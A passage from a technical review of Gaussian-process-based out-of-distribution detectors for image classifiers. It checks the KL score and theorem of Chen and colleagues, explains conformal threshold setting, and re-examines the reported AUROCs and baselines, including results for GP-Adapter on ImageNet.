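However, centering the scores also lowers the estimate of τ², and therefore the variances. In the two-point example with θ = 1, the estimate falls from 66 to 0.4. The outlier's score stays at 17.7, because with equal means the divergence depends only on the ratio of the variances, which is still 40. But ordinary differences between class members now increase their scores more. If all variances fall to a tenth, the class member's score rises from 0.26 to 2.5. The outlier's score is then about 7 times the member's, compared with about 380 times before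 centering.

Part of that wide gap comes from an arbitrary offset in the network's scores. A network that gives 10 to the correct class and 0 to the others produces the same probabilities as one that gives 0 and −10. In the second network, the correct-class scores already sit at the prior mean, so an emulator's mean would add almost nothing to outlier detection. Anyone using the KL score can check for this problem by computing the average correct-class score of each class. If a class's average is near zero, its detector relies on the variance alone.

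A zero prior mean is still a reasonable choice. But the mean falls and the variance rises for the same reason, which is that the input is far from the training data. With a single training point whose score is positive, outlier scores based on the mean and on the variance rank all inputs identically, so the 81 points from the mean mostly count the same evidence again. With more training points, the two rankings can differ. In the two-point example, the mean is 10.8 at the midpoint but 10 and 9 at the training inputs, so a score based on the mean would rate the midpoint as more typical than either training input.

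### A missing factor of one half

The KL formula in the table has ½ in front of the logarithm, but the formula that Chen and colleagues print does not:

log(σᵢ²/σ²) + [σ² + (μ − μᵢ)²]/(2σᵢ²) − ½

The correct term is the logarithm of the ratio of standard deviations, which equals half the logarithm of the ratio of variances. The printed version uses the ratio of variances but omits the factor of one half.

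In the worked example the error hardly matters. The class member scores 0.17 instead of 0.26, and the outlier 96.8 instead of 98.7. It matters when the means are close, since the score then depends only on the variances:

| Variance of the new input divided by that of the validation input | Correct formula | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
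| 10 | 3.35 | 2.20 |
| 40 | 17.7 | 15.8 |

A true KL divergence is never negative, but the printed formula gives −0.19 when the variance doubles. An input with twice the validation variance would therefore be scored as more typical than one with the same variance. As the variance rises, the printed score stays below its equal-variance value until the input's variance is about 3.5 times the validation variance. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the error changes the order of the inputs. It most affects inputs with a typical mean and a slightly raised variance, as near outliers may well have.

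Chen and colleagues repeat the printed formula in the proof of their theorem, and the paper does not show which version they used in the experiments, so the error may be only in the text. Someone reproducing their results should use the correct formula first and try the printed one if the numbers don't match.

### Comparisons between scores

Kemmler and colleagues compared four of the scores on Caltech 101, averaging over 50 random splits into training and test images. They also looked for defects in two wire ropes after training on ten meters of intact rope. *Divergence-Based One-Class Classification Using Gaussian Processes*, by Bodesheim, Rodner and colleagues, reports a similar comparison on 1,000 ImageNet categories with 50 training images each, with the kernel width and the noise tuned on separate images. The table gives the AUROC, which for ImageNet is the median over categories.

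| Test | Variance | Mean | Mean over standard deviation | Density at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, color features | 76.6% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| Caltech, gray-scale edge features | 69.2% | 69.3% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Wire rope, obvious defects | 93.2% | 93.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Wire rope, subtle defects | 76.8% | 77.1% | not reported | not reported |
| ImageNet, kernel tuned | 74.1% | 76.7% | not reported | 75.1% |

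With color features, the variance did significantly better than every other method that Kemmler and colleagues tried. On ImageNet, the mean did better than the variance, but the difference was small compared with the variation between categories, which had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. Bodesheim and colleagues report no significance test for this difference.

Performance seems to depend heavily on the kernel width. With 100 training photographs of leopards, Kemmler and colleagues raised the AUROC of the mean above 90% by adjusting the width, higher than the variance had reached with the original kernel. On their bacteria task, where the width was badly set, the variance flagged 77% of the spectra from unknown strains and accepted 76% of those from known strains, while the mean flagged only 43% and accepted 83%. They conclude that neither score is better in general.

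Bodesheim and colleagues also tried a divergence, twelve years before Chen and colleagues, but used it differently. They add the new input to the training set with the label "member", and separately with the label "not a member", then classify the input again with each updated GP. If the input lies far from the data, the GP repeats whichever label it was given. If it lies among class members, their labels counteract the "not a member" label, and the two predictions differ less. The outlier score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that stays between 0 and 1. On ImageNet its median AUROC was 75.7%, or 75.5% in a second version, which beat the variance but not the plain mean.

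All these tests used constant targets. In an emulator, the mean also follows the network's score from image to image, and none of the tests shows whether that helps. Chen and colleagues also don't compare their KL score with the variance alone. The variance is simpler and doesn't depend on the level of the network's scores, so it is a sensible baseline, and the KL score is worth keeping only if it outperforms the variance.

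### Which class's GP to consult

Chen and colleagues consult only the GP of the class that the network picks.

When the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the detector scores the image with the dog GP. If the cat's features lie far from those of the training dogs, the variance is high and the detector flags the image. This counts as a false alarm because the cat is in-distribution, but most users would welcome it because the label is wrong. If the network made the mistake because the cat's features are close to those of the training dogs, the variance is low and the detector does not flag the image.

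The detector could instead evaluate every GP and use the lowest share of prior variance as the score. A cat near the training cats would then pass even when the network labels it a dog, so the detector would raise fewer false alarms but let more wrong labels through. An outlier would also be more likely to pass, since it could be near any of the classes. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes of 1,300 images each, computing the variances takes about 1.7 billion multiplications per input, roughly as many as running the network.

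Saito and colleagues consult every class in GP-Adapter. They apply softmax to the predictive means of all classes, take the highest probability p, and multiply it by a factor that depends on the highest and lowest variances across the classes:

confidence = p × [1 + (σ²max − σ²min)/(σ²max + σ²min)]

Low confidence marks an input as OOD. They use the spread because an in-distribution image lies close to one class and far from the others, so its variances range widely, whereas an outlier has high variances for every class. The factor is 1.82 when the variances range from 0.1 to 1, and 1.05 when they range from 0.9 to 1.

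In their histograms, the spread separated in-distribution images from outliers better than the variance of the predicted class did. Including the factor raised the AUROC in all three versions of the method. The gain was modest for GP-Adapter alone and larger when they combined it with CoOp, which learns its text prompts and tends to make the softmax confidence sharper. The AUROC test compared including the factor with using no variance at all, so only the histograms support using the spread instead of the predicted class's variance.

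The formula uses raw variances, although each class has its own prior variance. If the prior variances range from 0.25 to 1, an input far from every class gets these same variances and a factor of 1.6, as if it were close to one of the classes. Dividing each variance by its class's prior variance fixes this, because the ratios for such an input are all 1, which makes the factor 1.

With many classes, an input is nearly always far from at least one of them, so the highest share is close to 1. If u is the lowest share, the factor becomes 2/(1 + u), which depends only on the nearest class. For an emulator with a squared exponential kernel, using the spread would therefore be almost the same as using the lowest variance, and would differ from the method of Chen and colleagues only when the nearest class isn't the one the network picked. Even then, GP-Adapter's results may not carry over, because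 its combined variance gives the text GP about 32 times the weight of the image GP. The text GP has a linear kernel, so the argument about distance applies to only a small part of the variance.

Distances to the other classes can still be informative when they don't level off. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) start from the distance between an input's logits and those of its k-th nearest training example. They add the corresponding distance within the closest class and subtract the average distance to the remaining classes. An input that is moderately close to several classes therefore gets a high score.

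They trained a small network on 5,000 handwritten digits and tested it on four outlier datasets. The extra terms raised the average AUROC from 92.2% to 94.0%. For a Bayesian version of the network, which averages over many possible settings of the weights, it rose from 92.5% to 96.4%. With only 500 training digits, the extra terms slightly lowered the ordinary network's AUROC, from about 86% to 85%.

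A GP's variance can't provide this kind of contrast unless the length-scales are long, because with shorter ones the variance is close to the prior variance whether a class is moderately or very far away. To use the contrast, a detector would have to compute the distances between features separately and add them to the GP's score.

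## Setting the threshold without outliers and what it guarantees

Without examples of outliers, a user can set the threshold only by its false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags (one minus the acceptance rate). Estimating this rate requires in-distribution inputs whose scores are distributed like those of future in-distribution inputs.

### Why the training images cannot set the threshold

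A GP without noise has zero variance at its own training points. If the outlier score were the variance alone, a threshold taken from those points would be zero, and the detector would flag practically every new image. A small noise term barely helps, because with η = 10⁻⁶ the variance at a training point is at most a millionth of the prior variance, whereas the variance for a new member of the class was 13% of the prior variance in the earlier 32-feature example.

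With the KL score, the error is in the opposite direction, because the score also rises when the variance is unusually low. Compared with validation images at 13% of the prior variance, a training image with a millionth of the prior variance scores about 5.4 if the means are equal. An infinitely distant input with the same mean would score only 2.3, so its variance alone could never push it over a threshold based on training images.

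Chen and colleagues therefore split the in-distribution data, using 80% to fit the GPs and 20% for validation. Their MNIST and ImageNet splits were close to this, with 10,000 ImageNet photographs for fitting and 1,500 for validation. For a 95% acceptance rate, the threshold γₖ for class k is the 95% quantile of that class's validation scores.

The validation images should be new to both the network and the GPs. Because of neural collapse, images from the network's training set would probably get lower scores than new images, which would make the threshold too low.

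Using a separate threshold for each class prevents one class from receiving most of the false alarms. With ten equally common classes and a single threshold, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean a rate of 50% in one class and zero in the others.

### The error from a small validation set

The 2,000 validation digits amount to about 200 per class. Suppose a threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 5%. The share of 200 validation images above it then has a standard error of

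√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. A user who asks for 5% may well get 3.5% or 6.5% in a particular class. With 150 images per class, as in the ImageNet experiment, the standard error is 1.8 points. Reducing it to half a point would take 1,900 images per class.

Errors in different classes partly cancel, so the overall acceptance rate is more accurate than the rates for single classes. With ten equally common classes and 200 validation images each, its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 95.5% on new digit images and 94.6% on new ImageNet photographs, which are consistent with errors of this size.

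### A rank rule for any sample size

Conformal prediction methods turn any model's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies their use for detecting outliers.

The argument relies only on ranks, so it holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the GP. Take the 200 validation scores of a class and add the score of a new in-distribution input. If nothing distinguishes the new input from the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 201. Suppose the detector flags the input when its score exceeds the 191st smallest validation score. The new score must then be among the top ten of the 201 to be flagged, which has a probability of 10/201, or 4.98%.

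In general, for n validation images and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the validation score with rank

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest and rounding up. For n = 200 and α = 0.05 this is 190.95, rounded up to 191. The ordinary 95% quantile is roughly the 190th score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 11/201, or 5.5%.

The correction matters more in small classes. With 18 images and a 5% rate, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) includes an infinite value in the list of scores, and under that convention the detector flags nothing in such a class. A 5% rate requires at least 19 validation images per class, or 19,000 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a 1% rate requires at least 99 per class. A user with fewer images could pool the classes under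 one threshold and use the share of prior variance as the score.

### Exchangeability

The rank argument assumes that the validation inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a case where the assumption fails because a developer collects the validation images in the morning and uses the system in the afternoon, when the light is different. A detector with a threshold set on the morning images might flag far more than 5% of ordinary afternoon scenes.

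If the same kinds of input occur in new proportions, weighting the validation scores can restore the guarantee. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that weighting cannot correct for inputs unlike any in the validation set. Users normally also have to estimate the weights from a sample of the new inputs, which for an OOD detector may already contain outliers.

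The detector chooses the threshold for a new input by its predicted class, so the user should also group the validation images by predicted class for the guarantee to hold within each class. If a user groups them by true label instead, a 5 that the network mistakes for a 3 never contributes to the threshold for 3s. If the network mislabels 2% of new digits and the detector flags all the mislabeled ones, the overall false-alarm rate could then reach 6.9% instead of 5%. Grouping by predicted class avoids this by raising the threshold, which leaves more mislabeled digits unflagged.

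### Comparing validation images with themselves

Hennhöfer and colleagues also require the scoring rule to be the same for validation and new inputs. The KL score of Chen and colleagues breaks this condition slightly, because it averages an input's divergence from every validation image in the class. For a validation image, one of the 200 divergences is its divergence from itself, which is zero. A new input's average includes no such zero, so the validation scores are about 0.5% too low.

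The resulting bias is small. If the predicted means are normally distributed with equal variances, it raises a 5% false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Using half of the validation images to compute the divergences and the other half to set the threshold would remove the bias. With 200 images, however, this would raise the standard error from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, an increase larger than the bias itself.

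An exact solution that keeps all the data is to add the new input to the comparison set and score all 201 inputs against all 201, so that each has one zero. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) allows this because a score may depend on the validation and test inputs, as long as reordering them does not change the score. Using the variance alone also avoids the problem, because it involves no comparison with validation images.

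### The guarantee for one validation set

The rank rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average over many possible validation sets, but a user has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that the rate can be too high for a user who draws an "unlucky" set.

For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a known distribution. With 200 images and the 191st score as the threshold, the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 191. It has a 90% chance of lying between about 2.7% and 7.7%, and a 45% chance of exceeding 5%.

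In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this distribution on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They divided the photographs into 53 validation sets of about 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a nominal rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining photographs. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points for validation sets of that size.

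A user who needs assurance about their particular set can choose a higher threshold. With 200 images, the 195th score keeps the true rate below 5% with 94% probability. This higher threshold lowers the average rate to 3%, but it also catches fewer outliers. If all ten classes must meet the limit, the 197th score achieves this with about 91% probability and lowers the average rate to 2%.

### Many inputs and few outliers

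Even when the false-positive rate is exactly 5%, most alarms can be false. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are outliers. It wrongly flags about 500 in-distribution inputs, so at least 98% of its alarms are false.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this share instead. It uses p-values, which for one input is

p = (1 + number of validation scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

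Flagging an input when p ≤ α is equivalent to the rank rule. For a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below α, on average over validation sets.

The procedure needs a large validation set. With 200 validation images, no p-value can be below 1/201. If m = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the procedure flags nothing unless at least 498 inputs have p-values that low. In the example with 10 outliers a day, it would therefore hardly ever flag anything.

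### False alarms and detection

None of these rules ensures that the detector catches outliers. A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would have a false-alarm rate of 5% but catch only 5% of the outliers. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses a conformal threshold in robot control, states that its guarantee "applies only to in-distribution data".

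Ayad (2026), in *MouldIt*, shows how much detection can vary under the same threshold rule. He simulated pressure curves from a plastic molding process, including several kinds of fault, and left one kind at a time out of training. Each method flagged a curve if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the validation scores. With the largest dataset, the share of unknown faults flagged was:

| Method | Unknown faults flagged |
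|---|---|
| Neural network that reconstructs and classifies the curves | 80.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 73.5% |
| Distance to the nearest training curves | 64.1% |
| Random forest, low confidence | 30.1% |
| Logistic regression, low confidence | 1.5% |

Logistic regression did worse than random flagging would have, because it was more confident about most unknown faults than about many known curves.

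Guaranteeing detection requires an assumption about the outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method can guarantee detection in general, even if outliers and in-distribution inputs never overlap. A guarantee is possible if every outlier lies more than some known distance from all in-distribution inputs. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example then never misses an outlier, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows.

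### The theorem about distant inputs

Chen and colleagues offer a guarantee of this kind for their own detector. Their Theorem 1 states that it flags every input whose distance d from the class's data satisfies

d² > −½ log(2aλ/n)

The distance is to the nearest training or validation image, after scaling each feature by its length-scale. The class has n training images, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The quantity a is the threshold γ minus the average of log vᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance of validation image i divided by the prior variance.

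The goal of the proof is to find a lower bound on the score that exceeds the threshold. It uses the printed KL formula, which lacks a factor of one half.

1. Write the score as −log σ², plus the average of [σ² + (μ − μᵢ)²]/(2σᵢ²), plus the average of log σᵢ², minus ½.

2. No variance exceeds the prior variance τ². Replacing −log σ² with −log τ², and each σᵢ² in a denominator with τ², can only lower the score.

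3. Drop the squared differences between means, which cannot be negative. Replace the remaining σ² with its lower bound from earlier, τ²[1 − n exp(−2d²)/λ]. This leaves

   score ≥ (average of log vᵢ) − n exp(−2d²)/(2λ)

4. The detector flags the input if the right-hand side exceeds γ. Moving the average of log vᵢ to the other side turns this condition into

   −n exp(−2d²)/(2λ) > a, and therefore exp(−2d²) < −2aλ/n

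Chen and colleagues instead write exp(−2d²) < 2aλ/n, without the minus sign, and derive the theorem from this inequality. With the sign restored, a would have to be negative, because an exponential is always positive. But they note in the same proof that a is positive. Each vᵢ is below 1 and has a negative logarithm, so subtracting the average logarithm raises the threshold.

This argument fails even with more careful algebra, because the lower bound in step 3 is negative at every distance. If the validation images have 13% of the prior variance, the bound for an infinitely distant input is log 0.13, or −2.0, which is far below any plausible threshold. The correct KL formula raises the bound only to −1.0, which is still too low.

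### A counterexample

The proof is wrong, and the theorem is also false. Suppose there is one feature with θ = 1, and a class has two training inputs, at 0 and 100, with scores of 1 and −1. The two inputs are practically uncorrelated, so the maximum likelihood estimate of τ² is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Two validation inputs, at about 1.07 and 98.93, each have a correlation of √0.1, or 0.316, with the nearer training input.

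| Input | Predictive mean | Predictive variance | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation input at 1.07 | 0.316 | 0.9 | 0.111 |
| Validation input at 98.93 | −0.316 | 0.9 | 0.111 |
| Infinitely distant input | 0 | 1 | 0.058 |

The means of the two validation inputs differ by 0.632, and the square of this is 0.4. With the correct formula, the divergence between them is (0.9 + 0.4)/1.8 − 0.5 = 0.222. Each has a divergence of zero from itself, so both score 0.111, and any quantile of the two scores gives a threshold of 0.111. The distant input has the same divergence from both:

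½ log 0.9 + (1 + 0.1)/1.8 − 0.5 = 0.058

The detector therefore accepts it. An input at 50 gets practically the same score, although it is almost 49 units from the nearest data. According to the theorem, the detector should flag everything more than 0.87 units away. The theorem also fails with the printed KL formula, which gives the distant input a score of 0.006 and leaves the validation scores unchanged.

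The detector fails here because its score measures how unusual a prediction is compared with the validation predictions. The two validation predictions have opposite means, and the prediction for the distant input has a mean of zero, which lies between them. Its variance is only slightly higher than theirs, so on average it differs less from the validation predictions than they differ from each other.

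### How likely this is in practice

We can work out when this happens if all the validation images of a class have the same share v of the prior variance. Let m be the average of their predicted means, and μₜ the predicted mean of the image whose score sets the threshold. An infinitely distant input then passes if

(μₜ − m)² > m² + τ²(1 − v + v log v)

In the counterexample, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.005. In the earlier example with scores around 10, m is 10, τ² is 25 and v is 0.02, so the right side is 122.5. The threshold image's predicted score would have to differ from the class average by more than 11, which is very unlikely when the scores cluster around 10.

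The risk is much greater when a class's average score is close to zero, either because of an arbitrary offset in the network's scores or because the user subtracted the average before fitting. With m = 0 in the 32-feature GP whose new members have 13% of the prior variance, a distant input passes if the threshold image's predicted score is more than 0.78τ from zero. If the network's scores vary as this GP assumes, the predicted scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7τ, so about a quarter of the validation images score higher than an infinitely distant input. At a 95% acceptance rate, the detector would then accept even the most extreme outliers.

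### Checking an infinitely distant input

The user can test for this failure before running the detector. Putting the prior mean of 0 and the prior variance τ² into the short form of the KL score gives

s∞ = ½[A(τ² + m²) − log τ²] + c

where A, m and c are the constants already computed from the validation images. If s∞ is above γₖ, there is some distance beyond which the detector flags every input assigned to class k. If s∞ is below γₖ, the detector accepts every sufficiently distant input. The check takes one line of arithmetic per class and no outliers.

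Even when a class passes, the detector can still miss outliers whose features lie near the training data or differ from it only in features with very long length-scales. If the features are normalized, no input can be infinitely distant, so the user should replace 0 and τ² with the GP's mean and variance at a vector pointing away from the class.

If a class fails the check, the simplest solution is to use its variance as the score. The variance of a validation image is always below τ², so an infinitely distant input always exceeds the threshold. A version of Theorem 1 is true for this score. If the threshold is a share g of the prior variance, the lower bound on the variance shows that the detector flags every input with

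d² > ½ log(n / [λ(1 − g)])

Here d is the distance to the nearest training image. In the counterexample g is 0.9, so the detector flags every input more than 1.22 units from both training inputs. For a class of 1,000 images with g = 0.2, the guarantee starts at 3.2 units, even if λ is only a millionth. Typical class members in the 32-feature example are 1 unit apart, so the guarantee covers only inputs well outside the class. The detector will often flag closer inputs too.

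A user who wants to keep the KL score can apply both rules and flag an input if either score is too high. Setting each rule's false-alarm rate to 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

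## What the experiments show and how to test a detector

Chen and colleagues tested their detector on actual outliers in two experiments, one with handwritten digits as the in-distribution data and one with photographs.

### Results on handwritten digits

In the digit experiment, the GPs were fitted to 10,000 MNIST images and the thresholds were set on another 2,000. The acceptance rate was measured on 3,000 new digits, and the detection rate on 3,000 images from each of four other datasets. One of these, FashionMNIST, contains small grayscale pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits, and the other three contain photographs.

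| Outliers | Detected at 90.4% acceptance | Detected at 95.5% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 82.9% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 100% | 99.96% |

Photographs are easy to tell from handwritten digits. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses only the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of the network. With MNIST as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was at least 99.98% on four sets of photographs. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data and outliers that resemble it, its AUROC averaged 62.8%. The clothing images are therefore the more informative test of the GP detector, which missed about a quarter of them.

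### Results on photographs

The other experiment used ten ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data and test sets of 1,600 images each. The last column gives the detection rate that Chen and colleagues report for ODIN, an older detector that rescales the logits and perturbs the image.

| Outliers | GP at 89.6% acceptance | GP at 94.6% acceptance | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 61.7% | 41.7% | 49.6% |
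| iSUN (scenes) | 59.9% | 34.1% | 52.2% |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 69.1% | 51.1% | 57.7% |
| LSUN (scenes), resized | 65.5% | 36.9% | 54.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 52.7% | 30.6% | 41.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 29.4% | 17.8% | 31.0% |

With the threshold set to accept 94.6% of the known photographs, the GP detector caught 35% of the outliers on average. Flagging images at random with the same false-alarm rate would catch 5.4%, so the detector does better than chance but misses most outliers. Its detection rate is also very sensitive to the threshold. Accepting five percentage points more of the known photographs lowered the detection rate by 21 percentage points, because many outliers score about as high as the most unusual known photographs.

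The strangest result is that the detector caught fewer than one in five house-number images, which look nothing like the ImageNet classes. A Mahalanobis detector that had access to outlier labels separated them from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 93.8%, so some of the network's features probably do distinguish them. The 32 features given to the GPs may not, or the fitted length-scales may give too little weight to the ones that do. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results in general to the wide variation within each class of real objects, and do not examine the house numbers separately.

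### The printed AUROC is an average at one threshold

Chen and colleagues print two AUROCs for each set of outliers, one for each acceptance rate. There should be only one, since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. For FashionMNIST at the higher acceptance rate, the printed value is 85.51%, which is exactly the average of the acceptance rate and the detection rate:

(95.46% + 75.56%) / 2 = 85.51%

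The other digit results and the texture result in the photograph experiment follow the same rule. The remaining photograph results deviate from it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Software returns this average when someone gives it the detector's decisions instead of its scores. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, a pair of one in-distribution and one OOD input counts one half toward the AUROC if their scores are tied. If the only "scores" are accept and flag, a pair is in the right order when the detector accepts the in-distribution input and flags the outlier. It is a tie when the detector treats both alike. For acceptance rate a and detection rate d, the result is

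ad + ½[a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d] = ½(a + d)

This explains why the printed AUROC on CIFAR-10 rises from 95.2% to 97.7% when the acceptance rate goes up. The detector already caught every CIFAR-10 image, so the average had to rise with the acceptance rate. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the rise as a better balance between the two kinds of error.

The two thresholds still bound the true AUROC, because a threshold that accepts more known inputs accepts at least as many outliers. It must lie between 78.7% and 98.0% for FashionMNIST, and between 57.3% and 94.9% for textures in the photograph experiment.

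The rival methods' AUROCs do not follow the averaging rule, so they were presumably computed from the full scores. The paper reports an AUROC of 81.6% on FashionMNIST for the energy score, which combines all the logits into log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). That lies inside the range for the GP, so we cannot tell from the paper's figures which of the two has the higher AUROC.

### Faults in the baselines

The detection rates are easier to compare, since all the methods had a target acceptance rate of 95%. The GP detector had the highest detection rate on FashionMNIST. The table also lists AUROCs that Rajasekaran and colleagues report for the same pair of datasets with a different network. VOS trains the network on artificial outliers generated from the network's own features.

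| Method | FashionMNIST detected | AUROC in the same experiment | AUROC in Rajasekaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP emulator | 75.6% | 78.7% to 98.0% | not tested |
| Energy | 61.1% | 81.6% | not listed |
| VOS | 50.9% | 71.8% | not listed |
| Mahalanobis | 34.2% | 70.2% | 97.6% |
| ODIN | 5.9% | 25.0% | 94.9% |
| Nearest neighbor | not tested | not tested | 95.7% |

ODIN's AUROC of 25% means that it usually ranked clothing as more familiar than digits. Its AUROC fell to 4.2% on the reduced ImageNet images, and reversing the sign of the score would change that to 95.8%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* treats an AUROC far below 50% as a strong sign that something is structurally wrong with a test. A reversed sign or a faulty setting could produce such a result. The Mahalanobis detector caught none of the photographs and had an AUROC of exactly 50% on all three sets, as it would if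 it gave every image the same score.

Part of the explanation is that Chen and colleagues did not tune ODIN or Mahalanobis on outliers, but averaged the results over many settings, including bad ones. The figures in Rajasekaran and colleagues come from a benchmark that allows tuning. However, *OpenOOD* (2022), an earlier version of that benchmark, also tested plain softmax confidence, which has no settings to tune. With MNIST as the in-distribution data, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 91.5% on near outliers and 98.5% on far ones. A detector can therefore score far above 25% without being tuned on outliers.

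The energy score and VOS failed in the photograph experiment, with AUROCs of 1.8% to 9.4% for energy and 7.5% to 17.1% for VOS. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) tested both with 100 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data and reports 96.2% for energy and 97.3% for VOS on textures. Its classifier was different and probably better, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. A sign error might explain it, but the error would have to have entered between the two experiments, because energy reached 99.9% on CIFAR-10 in the digit experiment. Another possible explanation is that the photograph classifier does give outliers larger logits, for example because the outlier images were prepared differently.

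Mahalanobis did best in the photograph experiment, catching 60% of outliers on average, but the comparison is unfair to the GP because the Mahalanobis threshold there came from a model trained on both known and outlier labels. ODIN did not have this advantage and still caught more outliers than the GP on all six datasets, 48% against 35% on average, although Chen and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

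These problems do not affect the detector's own acceptance and detection rates, which show that a detector built without outliers can hold its false-alarm rate close to the target and catch images very unlike handwritten digits. (The paper's text gives acceptance rates of 88.0% and 94.2% for the digits, slightly below the 90.4% and 95.5% in the table.) The 14-percentage-point advantage over energy on FashionMNIST is too large to come from the choice of 3,000 test images, but it rests on a single reported result and might not recur with another network. The experiments do not support the claim that the method outperforms the state of the art, because several of the rival methods were not working properly and the ODIN figures for photographs contradict it.

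### GP-Adapter on ImageNet

Saito and colleagues tested their related detector, GP-Adapter, on a larger problem. They treated all 1,000 ImageNet classes as in-distribution and fitted the GPs to 16 images per class. They compared GP-Adapter with MCM, which applies softmax confidence to CLIP's similarity scores and needs no training images, and with LoCoOp. LoCoOp learns text prompts for CLIP, as CoOp does, and also trains them to have low similarity to the backgrounds of the training images. Each cell gives the AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

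| Outliers | MCM | GP-Adapter | LoCoOp | GP-Adapter with LoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.6% (30.9%) | 96.8% (15.8%) | 95.2% (23.8%) | 97.2% (12.7%) |
| SUN (scenes) | 92.6% (37.7%) | 92.4% (37.5%) | 93.9% (30.8%) | 93.6% (31.5%) |
| Places (scenes) | 89.8% (44.8%) | 90.4% (42.3%) | 91.2% (37.3%) | 91.6% (37.3%) |
| Textures | 86.1% (57.9%) | 89.4% (48.5%) | 91.1% (41.7%) | 91.9% (39.5%) |
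| Average | 90.76% (42.82%) | 92.12% (36.04%) | 92.85% (33.38%) | 93.58% (30.23%) |

The four AUROCs for GP-Adapter alone average 92.22%, so the printed 92.12% is probably a slip. With either figure, GP-Adapter does better than MCM and worse than LoCoOp, and combining it with LoCoOp does best. Adding the GP to LoCoOp lowers average FPR95 by 3.2 percentage points, and the nature photographs in iNaturalist account for 2.8 of them. On SUN, the combination is slightly worse than LoCoOp alone.

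The baseline could also have been stronger. *LoCoOp* (2023) reports results with two scores. MCM compares the whole image with each class, and GL-MCM adds the best match between any region of the image and any class. The average AUROC was 92.69% with MCM, close to the figure in the table, but with GL-MCM it was 93.52% and FPR95 was 28.66%. GP-Adapter with LoCoOp has practically the same AUROC as LoCoOp with GL-MCM and a slightly worse FPR95.

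Saito and colleagues probably computed FPR95 using the common definition, which counts known images as positive. They say that they count OOD inputs as positive, which would change the metric's meaning. But their figures for MCM match those in *LoCoOp*, which uses the common definition, to the second decimal, and their own reruns of CoOp are also close to the *LoCoOp* figures.

GP-Adapter needed eight images per class to do better than MCM, which uses no training images. With one, two or four, it did about as well as MCM, and its largest gain came between four and eight. With 100 ImageNet classes and 16 images each, GP-Adapter reached 96.95%, LoCoOp 96.97% and the two combined 96.91%, so adding the GP to LoCoOp did not help. With ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the combination reached 90.32%, 0.7 percentage points above LoCoOp.

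Saito and colleagues do not say how they chose the image GP's weight of 0.15 or the log-likelihood cap of −5, but these values had the highest AUROC in their tests on outlier benchmarks. If they chose the values from those tests, the reported results are somewhat too good. Changing the weight to 0.05 or 0.2 matters little, since the combination stays above 93.1%, but without the cap the combination is barely better than LoCoOp alone.

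The outliers in this benchmark are also fairly easy. *FA* (2025), which introduces another prompt-learning method for CLIP, reran LoCoOp on the harder NINCO dataset. LoCoOp's AUROC was about 73% there, compared with roughly 93% on the four sets above. Nobody appears to have tested GP-Adapter on NINCO, but it uses the same CLIP features, so it would probably lose much of its accuracy there too. *FA* also notes that SUN contains many images of known ImageNet classes, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them.

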